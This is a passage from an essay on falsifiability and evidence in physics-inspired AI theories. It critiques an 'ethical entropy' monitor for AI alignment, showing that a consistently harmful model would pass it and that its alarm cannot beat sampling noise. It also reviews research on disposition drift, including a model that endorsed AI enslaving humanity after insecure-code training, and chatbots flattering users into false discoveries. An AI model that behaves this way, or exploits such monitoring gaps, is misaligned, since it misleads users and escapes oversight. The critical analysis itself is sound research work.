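The philosopher Karl Popper thought that Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could explain anything that might happen, because their supporters could always adjust the explanation afterwards. By contrast, Einstein's theory of relativity made specific predictions about what astronomers should see, and these could have been wrong. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable.

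People often make the adjustment by changing what a word means. Suppose a designer predicts that a separation of powers will stop a group of AI agents from colluding. The agents collude anyway, and the designer replies that their powers were never truly separate. That may well be correct, for example if all the agents ran on copies of one model. But if "truly separate" means only "separate enough to prevent collusion", no experiment can count against the prediction.

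Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's approach, allowed scientists to protect their central ideas in this way for a while. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its members keep and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. A revision is progressive if it predicts a new, unexpected fact. If the revisions only account for past failures, the programme is degenerating. In the example, the designer could turn the excuse into a hypothesis by proposing that agents built on different models will not collude, and then testing it.

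### A free choice of analogies

Even a researcher who never adjusts a model can choose which model to borrow. Suppose a developer adds agents to a shared task. If performance improves, the group resembles a competitive market. If it gets worse, the group resembles herders who overgraze a common pasture. A sudden change suggests a phase transition, and no change suggests an equilibrium. Each comparison might be a reasonable hypothesis, but together they cover every result the developer could get.

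The odds of a lucky match rise quickly with the number of analogies on offer. If each of ten unrelated analogies has a one in ten chance of matching a result by luck, the chance that at least one of them matches is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Readers usually see only the analogy that matched.

### What a prediction earns

A simple calculation shows what these models lose by being so accommodating. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 10. A vague model gives each of them a probability of 0.1. A bold model gives outcome 7 a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. To compare the models after the experiment, we divide the probabilities they gave to what happened:

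$$\frac{P(7 \mid \text{bold})}{P(7 \mid \text{vague})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9 \qquad\qquad \frac{P(3 \mid \text{bold})}{P(3 \mid \text{vague})} = \frac{0.1/9}{0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If we started out thinking the models equally likely, outcome 7 should raise our confidence in the bold one to 90%, and any other outcome should lower it to 10%. Outcome 7 can raise our confidence this much only because the other outcomes would have lowered it by the same amount.

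Now suppose an analyst waits for the result, sees a 7, and then presents the bold model. The analyst could have presented any of ten such models, one for each outcome, and would have chosen a different one if a different number had come up. If nothing favoured any of the ten beforehand, each deserves a tenth of the weight, and the probability that they jointly gave to outcome 7 is

$$\frac{1}{10}\times 0.9 + \frac{9}{10}\times\frac{0.1}{9} = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1$$

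This is the same as the result's probability under the vague model, so the ratio is 1 and the analyst has gained nothing. We can use the result to decide which of the ten bold models to prefer if one of them is right, but it gives us no reason to think that one of them is.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, similarly holds that a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and would very probably have failed if it were false. The claim that one of the analyst's ten models would give the result a probability of 0.9 did not face a severe test, because it would have passed whatever the result was.

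The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment about the same contrast. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, then recites the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both now assert the same sequence, but we would believe only the second person about the last toss. The chance of correctly guessing 99 fair tosses is one in $2^{99}$, so that person very probably has some reliable method. In *State of the field*, Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus consider a scientist who pretends to have predicted data that she had already collected. The pretence would seem pointless unless people expected a prediction to count for more than an account of data already collected.

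### When fitted data are good evidence

Some philosophers think that prediction has no special value. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly "impress the ignorant vulgar", and Keynes called their peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that somebody who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has other grounds for it, and that these grounds support it no matter when it was proposed. The calculation is consistent with his view, since if a well-supported theory had singled out outcome 7, the full ratio of nine would count in its favour even if everyone already knew the result.

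The standard example is Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had measured its slow rotation long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, but Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts it as a prediction because Einstein apparently did not use the orbit to build the theory.

Data can support a hypothesis even if someone designed it to fit them. The philosopher Ronald Giere denied this, arguing that such data "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets, replacing each before the next draw, and 300 are black. We conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis directly from the data, and the data support it very well. Similarly, one pair of voltage and current readings supports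 the value we calculate from it for a wire's resistance, provided we already know that Ohm's law holds for the wire.

Howson's example works because we understand how drawing tickets produces the data and are missing only one number. In the earlier calculation, this would be like knowing that one of the ten bold models is right and having to find out which. A researcher who fits an equation from physics to an AI system seldom knows this much, because whether the equation applies to AI is usually still in dispute.

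Dellsén adds an argument against the view that only predicted data can support a theory. Scientists often revise a successful theory to cover one further finding. If data could not support a theory designed to fit them, the revised version would lose all the support the original had. Dellsén also sees an advantage in accommodation, or building a theory around existing data. Researchers who have publicly committed themselves to a prediction may be tempted to fake the data that would confirm it. Those who start from existing data could not have faked them for the theory's sake. Climate scientists, for example, tune their models to past records, and critics cannot reasonably say that they invented the records to suit the models.

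Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), offer what seems the best compromise. A model overfits when it follows the accidents of one data set along with the underlying pattern, and so does badly on the next. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when researchers fail to guard against overfitting. Statisticians can do so by penalising complicated models or by holding back some of the data for a test. Nobody has a formula for how complicated "society" or "entropy" is as a description of AI, so the only practical safeguard for loosely worded analogies is to hold back some data.

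### The free energy principle

One of the most ambitious borrowed models comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who adapted mathematics from statistical physics and machine learning to describe the brain, and later any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. According to the free energy principle, such a system behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy:

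$$F = -\ln p(o) + D, \qquad D \ge 0$$

Here $o$ is what an organism senses, and $p(o)$ is the probability of sensing it under the organism's internal model. The surprise, $-\ln p(o)$, is large when that probability is low. $D$ measures how far the organism's estimate of what caused the sensation falls short of the best estimate its model allows. Since $D$ is never negative, surprise cannot exceed $F$. An organism can reduce $F$ by improving its estimate of the cause, or by acting so that it senses what it expects.

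An obvious objection to the principle that animals avoid surprise is that such an animal would find a dark room and stay there. Defenders reply that animals expect food, light and movement, so an endless stay in a dark room would be very surprising. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the principle compatible with almost any behavior. A hibernating bear does stay in the dark, and we can say that it expects darkness in winter. If we infer an animal's expectations from its behavior, the two will always agree.

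In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that Friston and other supporters accept this. Byrnes does not make this criticism of a narrower hypothesis that could be false, namely that one particular brain system, formed by the cortex and thalamus, makes predictions and learns from its errors.

Andrews (2021) argues in *The math is not the territory* that both praise and criticism of the free energy principle have largely missed the point. Andrews separates a model's structure, which is its mathematics, from its construal, which is what scientists take the mathematics to represent. On this view the principle is only a structure, so asking whether it is falsifiable is like asking whether calculus is. Scientists can falsify the models they build with it, such as one that specifies what a person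 expects in a gambling task and predicts when they will switch bets.

Other critics accuse users of the principle of confusing the map with the territory, by treating features of the mathematics as features of the brain. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that this accusation is itself a fallacy. Another defender, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, finds none of Byrnes's arguments both valid and strong. This defender expects active inference, the theory of behaviour based on the principle, to fail as a general account of agents, but thinks it may remain useful, as Newton's mechanics has. The comparison is too generous to active inference, because astronomers used Newton's mechanics to predict the date of a comet's return and could check the prediction.

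Andrews's defence seems right to me only about the mathematics, and it limits what anyone can argue from the principle. If a model built with the principle predicts people's bets correctly, that supports the model's specific assumptions about what those people expect. The principle would also have been compatible with the opposite result, so the correct prediction is not evidence for a different model built with it, whether of a brain or of an AI system.

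### Straight lines on logarithmic paper

The free energy principle is hard to test because it is so general. A power law is a much more specific claim, yet researchers have often accepted power laws on evidence that could hardly have gone against them. A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value $x$ falls as a fixed power of $x$:

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln p(x) = -\alpha\ln x + \text{constant}$$

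A power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Researchers have looked for such lines since the economist Vilfredo Pareto studied wealth in the late nineteenth century. Materials at a critical point, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism, also follow power laws, so a straight line can tempt researchers to think that a brain or a network is at a critical point too.

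Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that a straight line is weak evidence for a power law. They drew 100 numbers from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They also generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and fitting a line to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5 or less. Goldstein, Morris and Yen had also found such fits biased, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*.

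A better way to estimate the exponent is maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the data most probable. For $n$ observations above a minimum $x_{\min}$, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

But as *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out, this method returns an exponent whatever the data. With $x_{\min} = 1$, a hundred copies of the number 4 give $1 + 1/\ln 4$, or about 1.72, although they look nothing like a power law.

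Clauset and colleagues therefore added a test that the power law could fail. They simulated thousands of data sets from the fitted power law, fitted a new power law to each, and counted how many matched their own fit less closely than the real data matched theirs. If no more than a tenth did, they rejected the power law. Otherwise, they compared it with rival curves. They applied this method to 24 data sets for which other researchers had proposed power laws. The power law failed for seven, including the sizes of California earthquakes and American wildfires. It passed for the other 17, but only one of these, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, had no plausible rival curve. For most of the others, a log-normal curve, which describes quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve, fit about as well.

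Which curve is right often doesn't matter, because an engineer may only need to know that very large values occur. It does matter when someone extends the curve beyond the data, because two curves that are indistinguishable over the observed range can give vastly different probabilities for a major earthquake. Safety engineers worry most about rare, large failures.

A dispute about networks shows that the number of cases a model fits can also depend heavily on its definition. Network scientists often say that real networks are "scale-free", meaning that the number of connections per member follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks and found the strongest evidence of this in 4% of them and the weakest in 52%. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues replied in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018) that nobody should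 expect perfect power laws in real data. They used a broader definition, which allows deviations as long as the exponent that governs the largest values is unaffected, and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. Both groups stated their definitions, so readers can choose between them, but someone might count cases using the loose definition and then draw conclusions as if those cases met the strict one.

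Even a genuine power law doesn't show how it arose. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015) reports power laws in networks that were not at a critical point. To conclude that a system is critical, a researcher needs other evidence that would be unlikely if the system were not critical.

### Why readers miss the problem

An equation can make a claim more impressive without making it more testable. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that some readers admire mathematics they cannot follow. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research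 from 0 to 100.

Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects", followed by an equation. The sentence came from a paper on reaction times and had nothing to do with the abstract. Half the participants saw it in the first abstract and half in the second, so a difference in quality between the two papers could not explain the overall result. The table gives the average rating of the abstract with the equation minus the average rating of the one without it.

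| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage from the equation (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is modest, about a fifth of the standard deviation, and the figure for "other" comes from only 31 people. Experience did not seem to help, since people who had read more than 100 research reports showed at least as large an effect as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson thinks people without mathematical training cannot easily judge an equation, but did not test this explanation. Mathematical training would not necessarily protect readers from an unfalsifiable fit. Eriksson's equation was meaningless in its context, but an equation such as $\Delta D = d - w$ is meaningful and correct, and a mathematician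 could check every step without noticing that nobody had measured $w$.

Chatbots have made it much easier to write theories of this kind. In July 2025, JustisMills posted a warning, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The post lists common signs that a chatbot has misled its user. One is that the two have together discovered a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion". JustisMills explains that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and that the models are very good at inferring from a conversation what a user would like. A user who writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery will tend to get replies such a researcher would enjoy, whether or not the idea is any good.

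In September another member, eggsyntax, followed with *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, warning that such theories often combine several fields and typically use words such as "fractal", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence". These words all have exact meanings in some field, so they are easy to borrow without the measurements that go with them. To check an idea, eggsyntax recommends showing it to a model that has no record of the earlier conversation, without saying whose idea it is. The next step is to find a prediction that rival theories do not make, register it publicly, and run the experiment.

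Both posts describe the chatbots of 2025, and AI models have become much better at science since then. Better models will make fewer algebra mistakes, but a remainder is still not a measurement, even when the algebra is correct. As eggsyntax says in an addendum, a chatbot's involvement is not a reason to reject a theory, because an idea is right or wrong regardless of where it came from.

One reader objected that the post defined science too narrowly, since scientists also make observations, build instruments and find simpler explanations for known results. That is true, and a rule that required a new experiment from every theory would exclude a lot of good work. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but replied that the theories in question usually had a more basic fault, because their terms were too imprecise to support any concrete claim about the world.

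## Can a "second law" of AI behaviour justify a monitoring system?

The "Second Law of Intelligence" uses precise terms. Fadli defines a quantity called ethical entropy, measures it in four families of language models, and bases the monitor's alerts on it, so readers can check each step of the proposal.

The theory came first, in *The Second Law of Intelligence* (Fadli, 2025). Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment to the parameters from a small random batch of data, so the parameters change partly at random. Fadli argues that far more parameter settings produce misaligned behaviour than aligned behaviour, so a network in training will drift towards misalignment unless somebody keeps correcting it. A gas spreads through a room for a similar reason, since its molecules have vastly more ways to be spread out than to be gathered in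 one corner.

Training reliably teaches networks English, even though far more settings produce gibberish, because each adjustment moves the network towards settings that predict text better. Gas molecules undergo no such correction. Counting settings is therefore not enough to show where training will lead. Fadli could answer that the text supplies the correction, and that nothing comparable protects a model's values when developers later train it for something else. That is a reasonable worry about further training, but it gives no reason to expect drift in a model that has stopped learning.

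### Five classes of answer

To measure ethical entropy, Fadli sorts a model's answers into five classes: proper help, help that disregards the user's values or constraints, proper refusal, needless refusal, and irrelevant answers. A small language model does the sorting, after training on 1,500 answers that people had labelled. If $p_i$ is the share of a model's answers to a prompt that fall in class $i$, the ethical entropy is

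$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln p_i$$

$S$ is measured in nats, which are like bits but based on natural logarithms. It is zero if every answer falls in the same class, and reaches its maximum, $\ln 5$ or about 1.61, if the answers are spread evenly over all five.

Fadli used 100 prompts, half from a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and half from a set of harmful requests, and drew 100 answers to each. Fadli compared "base" models with versions that had received more alignment training, over 1,000 simulated interaction steps. The base models ended with an average entropy of 0.70 nats and the tuned models with 0.12, which is 83% lower.

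The law itself is a balance:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma - \gamma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rate at which entropy arises by itself and $\gamma$ is the "alignment work" that removes it. Fadli assumes that nobody does any appreciable alignment work on the base models, so their measured drift, about 0.013 nats a step, is taken to be $\sigma$. The tuned models hardly drift at all. Fadli infers that their training supplies work at a rate of

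$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \sigma - \frac{dS}{dt} \approx 0.013 - 0 = 0.013 \text{ nats a step}$$

and presents this figure as empirical support for the law.

### Alignment work as a remainder

The alignment work is inferred by subtraction, so the law would have fitted almost any measured drift. If the tuned models had drifted at 0.005 nats a step, their alignment work would have been calculated as 0.008. A tuned model that drifted faster than its base would need negative work, which the theory forbids. But nobody measured $\sigma$ in the tuned models either, so a supporter could explain the faster drift by saying that training had raised $\sigma$.

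One part of the law can be tested. If $\sigma$ can never be negative, the entropy of a base model should never fall steadily by itself. This prediction is fairly unlikely to fail for a model whose entropy starts near the bottom of the scale. In one of Fadli's case studies, the base model began at 0.32 nats, so its entropy had much more room to rise than to fall.

The theory paper also reports a validation, which Fadli did by having a computer solve the law's own equation, without running an AI model. The computer solved it 20 times with $\gamma$ set to zero and 20 times with $\gamma$ set to 20.4. The paper presents the results as a model with 7 billion parameters that drifts from 0.32 to 1.69 nats without alignment work and stays at zero with it. A statistical test gave a probability of about 4 in $10^{17}$ that chance alone would produce so large a difference. But the equation subtracts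 $\gamma$, so it will give lower values when $\gamma$ is larger, whether or not it describes any AI system.

### Variety and harm

$S$ measures how varied a model's answers are, and its formula does not include which class an answer belongs to, as these possible responses to a single prompt show.

| Answers to one prompt | Ethical entropy (nats) |
|---|---:|
| 97.5% proper help, 2.5% misaligned help | 0.12 |
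| 2.5% proper help, 97.5% misaligned help | 0.12 |
| 100% misaligned help | 0.00 |
| 50% proper help, 50% proper refusal | 0.69 |
| 20% in each class | 1.61 |

The first two models have the same entropy as Fadli's tuned models, although one is nearly always aligned and the other hardly ever is. The fourth never misbehaves and scores about the same as the base models. Such a mix is quite possible on a borderline request, such as a question about the maximum dose of a medicine, where a careful answer and a polite refusal may both be proper. (Because Fadli calculates entropy separately for each prompt, a model that always helps with harmless requests and always refuses harmful ones does score zero, as it should.)

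The theory paper briefly acknowledges that zero entropy means perfect alignment only "if that goal is the intended one". A monitor cannot assume that the goal is the intended one, because that is what it is supposed to check. Entropy would rise and then fall again if a model shifted gradually from good behaviour to bad, but it might not change if a developer replaced the model overnight with a consistently harmful version.

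Fadli suggests that regulators could require an entropy of at most 0.2 nats and alignment work of at least 0.01 nats per step. A consistently harmful model would meet the first standard. A developer could meet the second by choosing a worse base model for the comparison, since that raises $\sigma$ and therefore the inferred work. A model whose base version never drifted would fail the second standard, however well it behaved.

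*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) openly addresses a similar difficulty. It defines intelligence as the ability to make rare outcomes more probable, but random noise also produces rare outcomes. The measure therefore counts only "valid" outcomes, such as a sentence that makes sense or a program that runs. If a valid outcome has a probability of 0.001 without the system and 0.5 with it, the system scores $(0.5 - 0.001)/0.001 = 499$. What counts as valid depends on the domain and does not come from thermodynamics. Ethical entropy needs the same kind of judgement about which classes are bad, and Fadli's labels already contain it, so a monitor could simply report the share of answers in the misaligned classes.

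### Numbers that do not fit together

A base model that drifts at 0.013 nats a step for 1,000 steps would gain 13 nats, eight times the maximum entropy of 1.61. Starting from 0.32, it would reach the maximum after about 100 steps. But the base models finished at 0.70, so their average drift was at most 0.0007 nats a step. In the chatbot case study, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 in 500 interactions, or 0.00072 nats a step, about one-eighteenth of the reported rate.

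Fadli assumed a constant rate for the base models, though the entropy may instead have risen quickly at first and then levelled off. That would be a problem for the law, because the equation requires $\gamma = \sigma$ when entropy stops rising. Models that supposedly receive no alignment work would then have to be receiving exactly enough to stop the drift.

The choice of base models raises another problem. Fadli compared the true base model of Llama 3 with its tuned version, both of which Meta has published, and a less aligned version of GPT-4 with a more aligned one. Anthropic and Google have not released base models of Claude or Gemini, so Fadli used earlier products, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, as baselines for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fadli acknowledges that these comparisons show only relative differences in alignment. But the two substitutes had already had alignment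 training, so under the law they should have drifted much more slowly than the untuned Llama. Their reported rates are 0.012 and 0.013, against 0.013 for Llama, so either their earlier training did not align them or the measured rate reflects something else.

The measurement paper also gives a formula for $\sigma$:

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment in training, and the other factors describe how sensitive the network is to adjustments and how noisy they are. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so $\eta = 0$ and the formula gives $\sigma = 0$. Under Fadli's theory, the models in the experiment should therefore not have drifted. Their behaviour may well change during a long conversation as earlier messages accumulate in the input, but that is a different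 process from the random walk in the theory.

The theory paper predicts how much work a model needs to remain stable:

$$\gamma_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\ln N$$

For a model with $N = 7\times10^9$ adjustable numbers and $\lambda_{\max} = 1.2$, the predicted value is 13.6. The larger Llama in the experiments was apparently stable with 0.013, about a thousandth as much. It may be wrong to compare the two figures, because a step of training differs from a step of conversation. If so, the second paper did not measure the quantity the first predicts.

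### The alarm

Fadli's monitor draws 50 answers to each new prompt, calculates $S$, and raises an alert if the result differs by more than 0.001 nats from the result for the previous prompt. It then triggers retraining. Suppose a perfectly stable model gives a misaligned answer with probability $p = 0.025$ and otherwise helps properly, so that its true entropy is 0.12. Random variation in a sample of $k = 50$ answers gives the estimate a standard deviation of roughly

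$$\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} \approx 3.66 \times 0.022 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

The noise is 80 times the alert threshold, so the monitor could not detect a change as small as 0.001. With no misaligned answers among the 50, the estimate is 0; with one it is 0.098, and with two it is 0.168. Two successive samples would contain different numbers of misaligned answers about 73% of the time, and each time the monitor would raise an alert and trigger retraining of a model that had not changed. To reduce the noise to 0.001, Fadli would need more than 300,000 answers to each prompt.

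The prompts also differ, so the entropy can change a lot without any drift, such as when an easy request follows a borderline one. The alert goes off whether the entropy rises or falls. The published procedure lists a limit of 0.2 nats on the entropy itself but never uses it.

Fadli's description in words is more sensible than the procedure because it measures the change over a sliding window. Over 100 interactions, a drift of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 0.1 nats, which is comparable to the noise. But the case-study chatbot that Fadli uses as an example of value drift would gain only 0.07 nats in that time, so it would count as stable.

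Three people who labelled answers independently agreed closely, and the classifier's entropy scores had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs on 200 answers held back from training, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.12 probably reflects a real difference in behaviour. The lower figure is hard to interpret, though, because the classifier mistakes proper help for misaligned help 2.1% of the time, which would give a model that never misbehaved an apparent entropy of about 0.10. Fadli reports that mislabelling 10% of answers at random changed the entropy by less than 0.02 nats, but for a model near 0.12 the same mislabelling should raise it to about 0.5.

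### Drift without a second law

Models change after developers have tested them, and a safety architecture has to allow for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews evidence that further training on one subject can alter behaviour on others. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then generated statements that AI should enslave humanity. Other researchers found that training on entirely harmless material can weaken a model's safety training.

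Kaplan first checked its method for measuring such changes with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Kaplan then trained versions of two small models further on medical advice, varying the proportion that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%, and looked for changes in how readily they sought extra resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Harmful advice produced a far larger shift than correct advice, but a single score for all the questions would have missed it because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

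One of the models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training increased, but with reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, in only two models, so the experiment doesn't show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. It does give engineers a reason to retest a model after every round of training, with reasoning both on and off.

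*ContextEcho* (2026) also found drift within single long sessions. It tested 23 models from 10 organisations for changes in their characteristic manner during long coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed at all. Among Anthropic's models alone, the measured drift ranged from −0.05 to +0.83, a spread of nearly 30% of the scale. Fadli reports almost no drift in released models like these. Manner is not the same as values, but the wide variation makes a universal rate of drift look unlikely.

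Not all published drift figures describe real systems. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable and finds that drift accelerates afterwards. Both results come from simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions about drift.

The cause of drift affects what engineers should build. If entropy rises with time in every model, they need continuous monitoring of the kind Fadli proposes. If drift follows retraining, they can run a much larger and more precise test after each change. In that case, automatic retraining in response to false alarms could cause the drift it was meant to correct. If drift occurs within long sessions, a monitor could compare a model's answers to the same prompts early and late in the session.

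### Putting the law at risk

To test the law, researchers would have to measure alignment work separately from drift. They might count the pairs of answers that people compare during training. Suppose 10,000 comparisons reduce a base model's drift from 6 units to 4. If every comparison does the same amount of work, 20,000 should reduce it to 2, and a result of 3.5 would count against that version of the law. Fadli's equation does not relate work to comparisons, so researchers would have to add a rule that does before the experiment.

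The law should also forecast drift in models not used to develop it. Fadli's formula for critical work implies such a forecast. If sensitivity $\lambda_{\max}$ stays the same, the critical work is about 10% higher for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion. Researchers could test this by publishing the figure and then measuring both models.

A good experiment would distinguish the law from the more ordinary explanation that alignment training narrows a model's range of answers from the start and that neither the base model nor the tuned model drifts much afterwards. If that explanation is right, the two models' entropies would differ but stay roughly level. If the law is right, the gap between them should grow. The final values of 0.70 and 0.12 are compatible with both explanations.

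### Safety as physical feasibility

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to derive limits on AI from physics itself. Fagan treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency:

$$\chi = \frac{W}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

$W$ is the physical work a system does towards its goal, and $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information it irreversibly destroys in the process. On this view, safety means "dynamical feasibility", or staying within conditions under which a system can keep working. Fagan sets upper limits on a system's rate of work and its rate of irreversible processing, and requires it to recover from disturbances without exhausting its resources. These limits describe the conditions under which a stable system can exist, and are not meant as controls for engineers to write into software.

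Fagan acknowledges that a stable system can still be dangerous. A system that damages its own internal structure becomes less efficient and so limits itself, but highly intelligent systems that maintain their structure indefinitely are harder cases. Fagan hopes to keep these safe through "symbiotic" coupling, in which people and AI each do at least as well together as apart by a related measure of efficiency. But nothing in the physics explains why a powerful system would stay in such an arrangement if it could do better alone. Since $W$ is work towards whatever goal the system has, an efficient system can score equally well whether its goal is harmful or helpful.

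Fagan's simulations also build in some of what they are meant to confirm. In one, a simulated system has to remember past signals, and its efficiency is the amount $M$ that it remembers divided by a dissipation setting $\lambda$, apart from a constant:

$$\chi(\lambda) \propto \frac{M(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Fagan finds that efficiency, the ratio of memory to dissipation, rises as dissipation falls. Memory barely changes while $\lambda$ is small, so the ratio has to rise when dissipation falls. The simulation does show that this system can keep its memory with little dissipation, and that result could have been different.

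### An engineering principle

The *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* makes a more modest claim. ADE stands for Agent Delivery Engineering, a set of checks and protocols for groups of AI agents. Its entropy rule,

$$S(t) = S_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

means that disorder grows by the same percentage in each equal period of time. The paper presents the formula as a fit to experience and not as a physical law. A later version divides $\alpha$ by a coefficient $C_m$ for the capability of the model. Data on disorder can reveal only the ratio of the two, since $\alpha = 0.05$ with $C_m = 0.5$ gives the same curve as $\alpha = 0.1$ with $C_m = 1$. Someone would have to measure capability separately.

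The paper offers 33.6 days of monitoring as support, during which response times rose from 12.9 to 186.8 seconds. An exponential curve and a straight line fit those two readings equally well. Halfway through the period, the exponential gives about 49 seconds and the straight line about 100, so a reading from then would have helped tell them apart. Even a perfect exponential would not show that entropy was responsible, because the system's database grew from about 10 to 762 megabytes in the same period, which could slow down ordinary software too.

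ADE's main alarm, the Trust Margin, is a weighted average of eleven indicators, including five that the model assesses for itself. The paper admits that the weights are subjective. It describes a reading of 0.535 as a yellow warning that came before a collapse, but its own table puts 0.535 in the blue band, which calls only for closer observation. An ordinary fault can also easily pass for a general tendency towards disorder. In another incident, 98% of messages between agents seemed to be getting lost, until engineers found a bug that sent duplicates and caused the receiver to discard valid messages.

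Calling the rule a principle is more honest than calling it a law, but an engineer who relies on it still needs to know whether it is true. Much of ADE does not depend on the rule. For example, one protocol requires the receiving agent to confirm each delivery, and the paper reports that this cut message loss from 69–98% to almost none. That result is a reason to confirm deliveries whether disorder grows exponentially, linearly or not at all.

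### Landauer's limit

Thermodynamics applies literally to computers. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) discusses the connection through Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so appears to reduce entropy without doing work. One resolution is Landauer's principle that erasing information gives off heat. The demon must record what it learns about the molecules, and erasing those records produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed.

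The minimum heat for erasing one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules, so one watt of power would be enough to erase some $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits a second. Existing chips use far more energy than this.

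Every term in Landauer's formula has a meaning outside the formula. A physicist can measure the temperature $T$ with a thermometer and the heat with other equipment, then check whether the heat falls below the limit. Ethical entropy uses the same logarithmic formula as physical entropy, but that formula applies to any list of proportions, such as the colours of cars in a car park, and no law of physics makes those colours more varied over time. The second law of thermodynamics depends on how physical systems move among their states, which the entropy formula does not describe.

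Landauer's limit applies to every language model that erases information, but it hardly constrains what the model does. Because erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy, a cap on a data centre's electricity would in principle limit how many bits its computers could erase, but so loosely that it would rule out almost nothing. The limit also doesn't depend on what the bits mean, so the minimum energy needed is the same for a page of sound medical advice as for a page of dangerous advice that takes as many erasures to produce.

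## Which models from physics have predicted how neural networks learn?

Unlike Landauer's limit, some models borrowed from physics concern learning itself, and a few of these yielded predictions that an experiment could contradict. One prediction, about the shapes that a network's internal numbers should form, held in small networks. Another, about the stages of training, was challenged within months.

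### Belief states inside a transformer

A hidden Markov model is a system that moves among hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol at each move. For example, a machine might repeatedly print a 0, then a 1, then a random digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader who starts in the middle sees the digits but doesn't know the machine's place in the pattern, which is the hidden state.

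In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this machine to explain a prediction they drew from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems. The machine's hidden states are $S_0$ (about to print the fixed 0), $S_1$ (about to print the fixed 1) and $S_R$ (about to print the random digit). A reader's belief state is the list of probabilities the reader gives to each hidden state. It starts as $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$.

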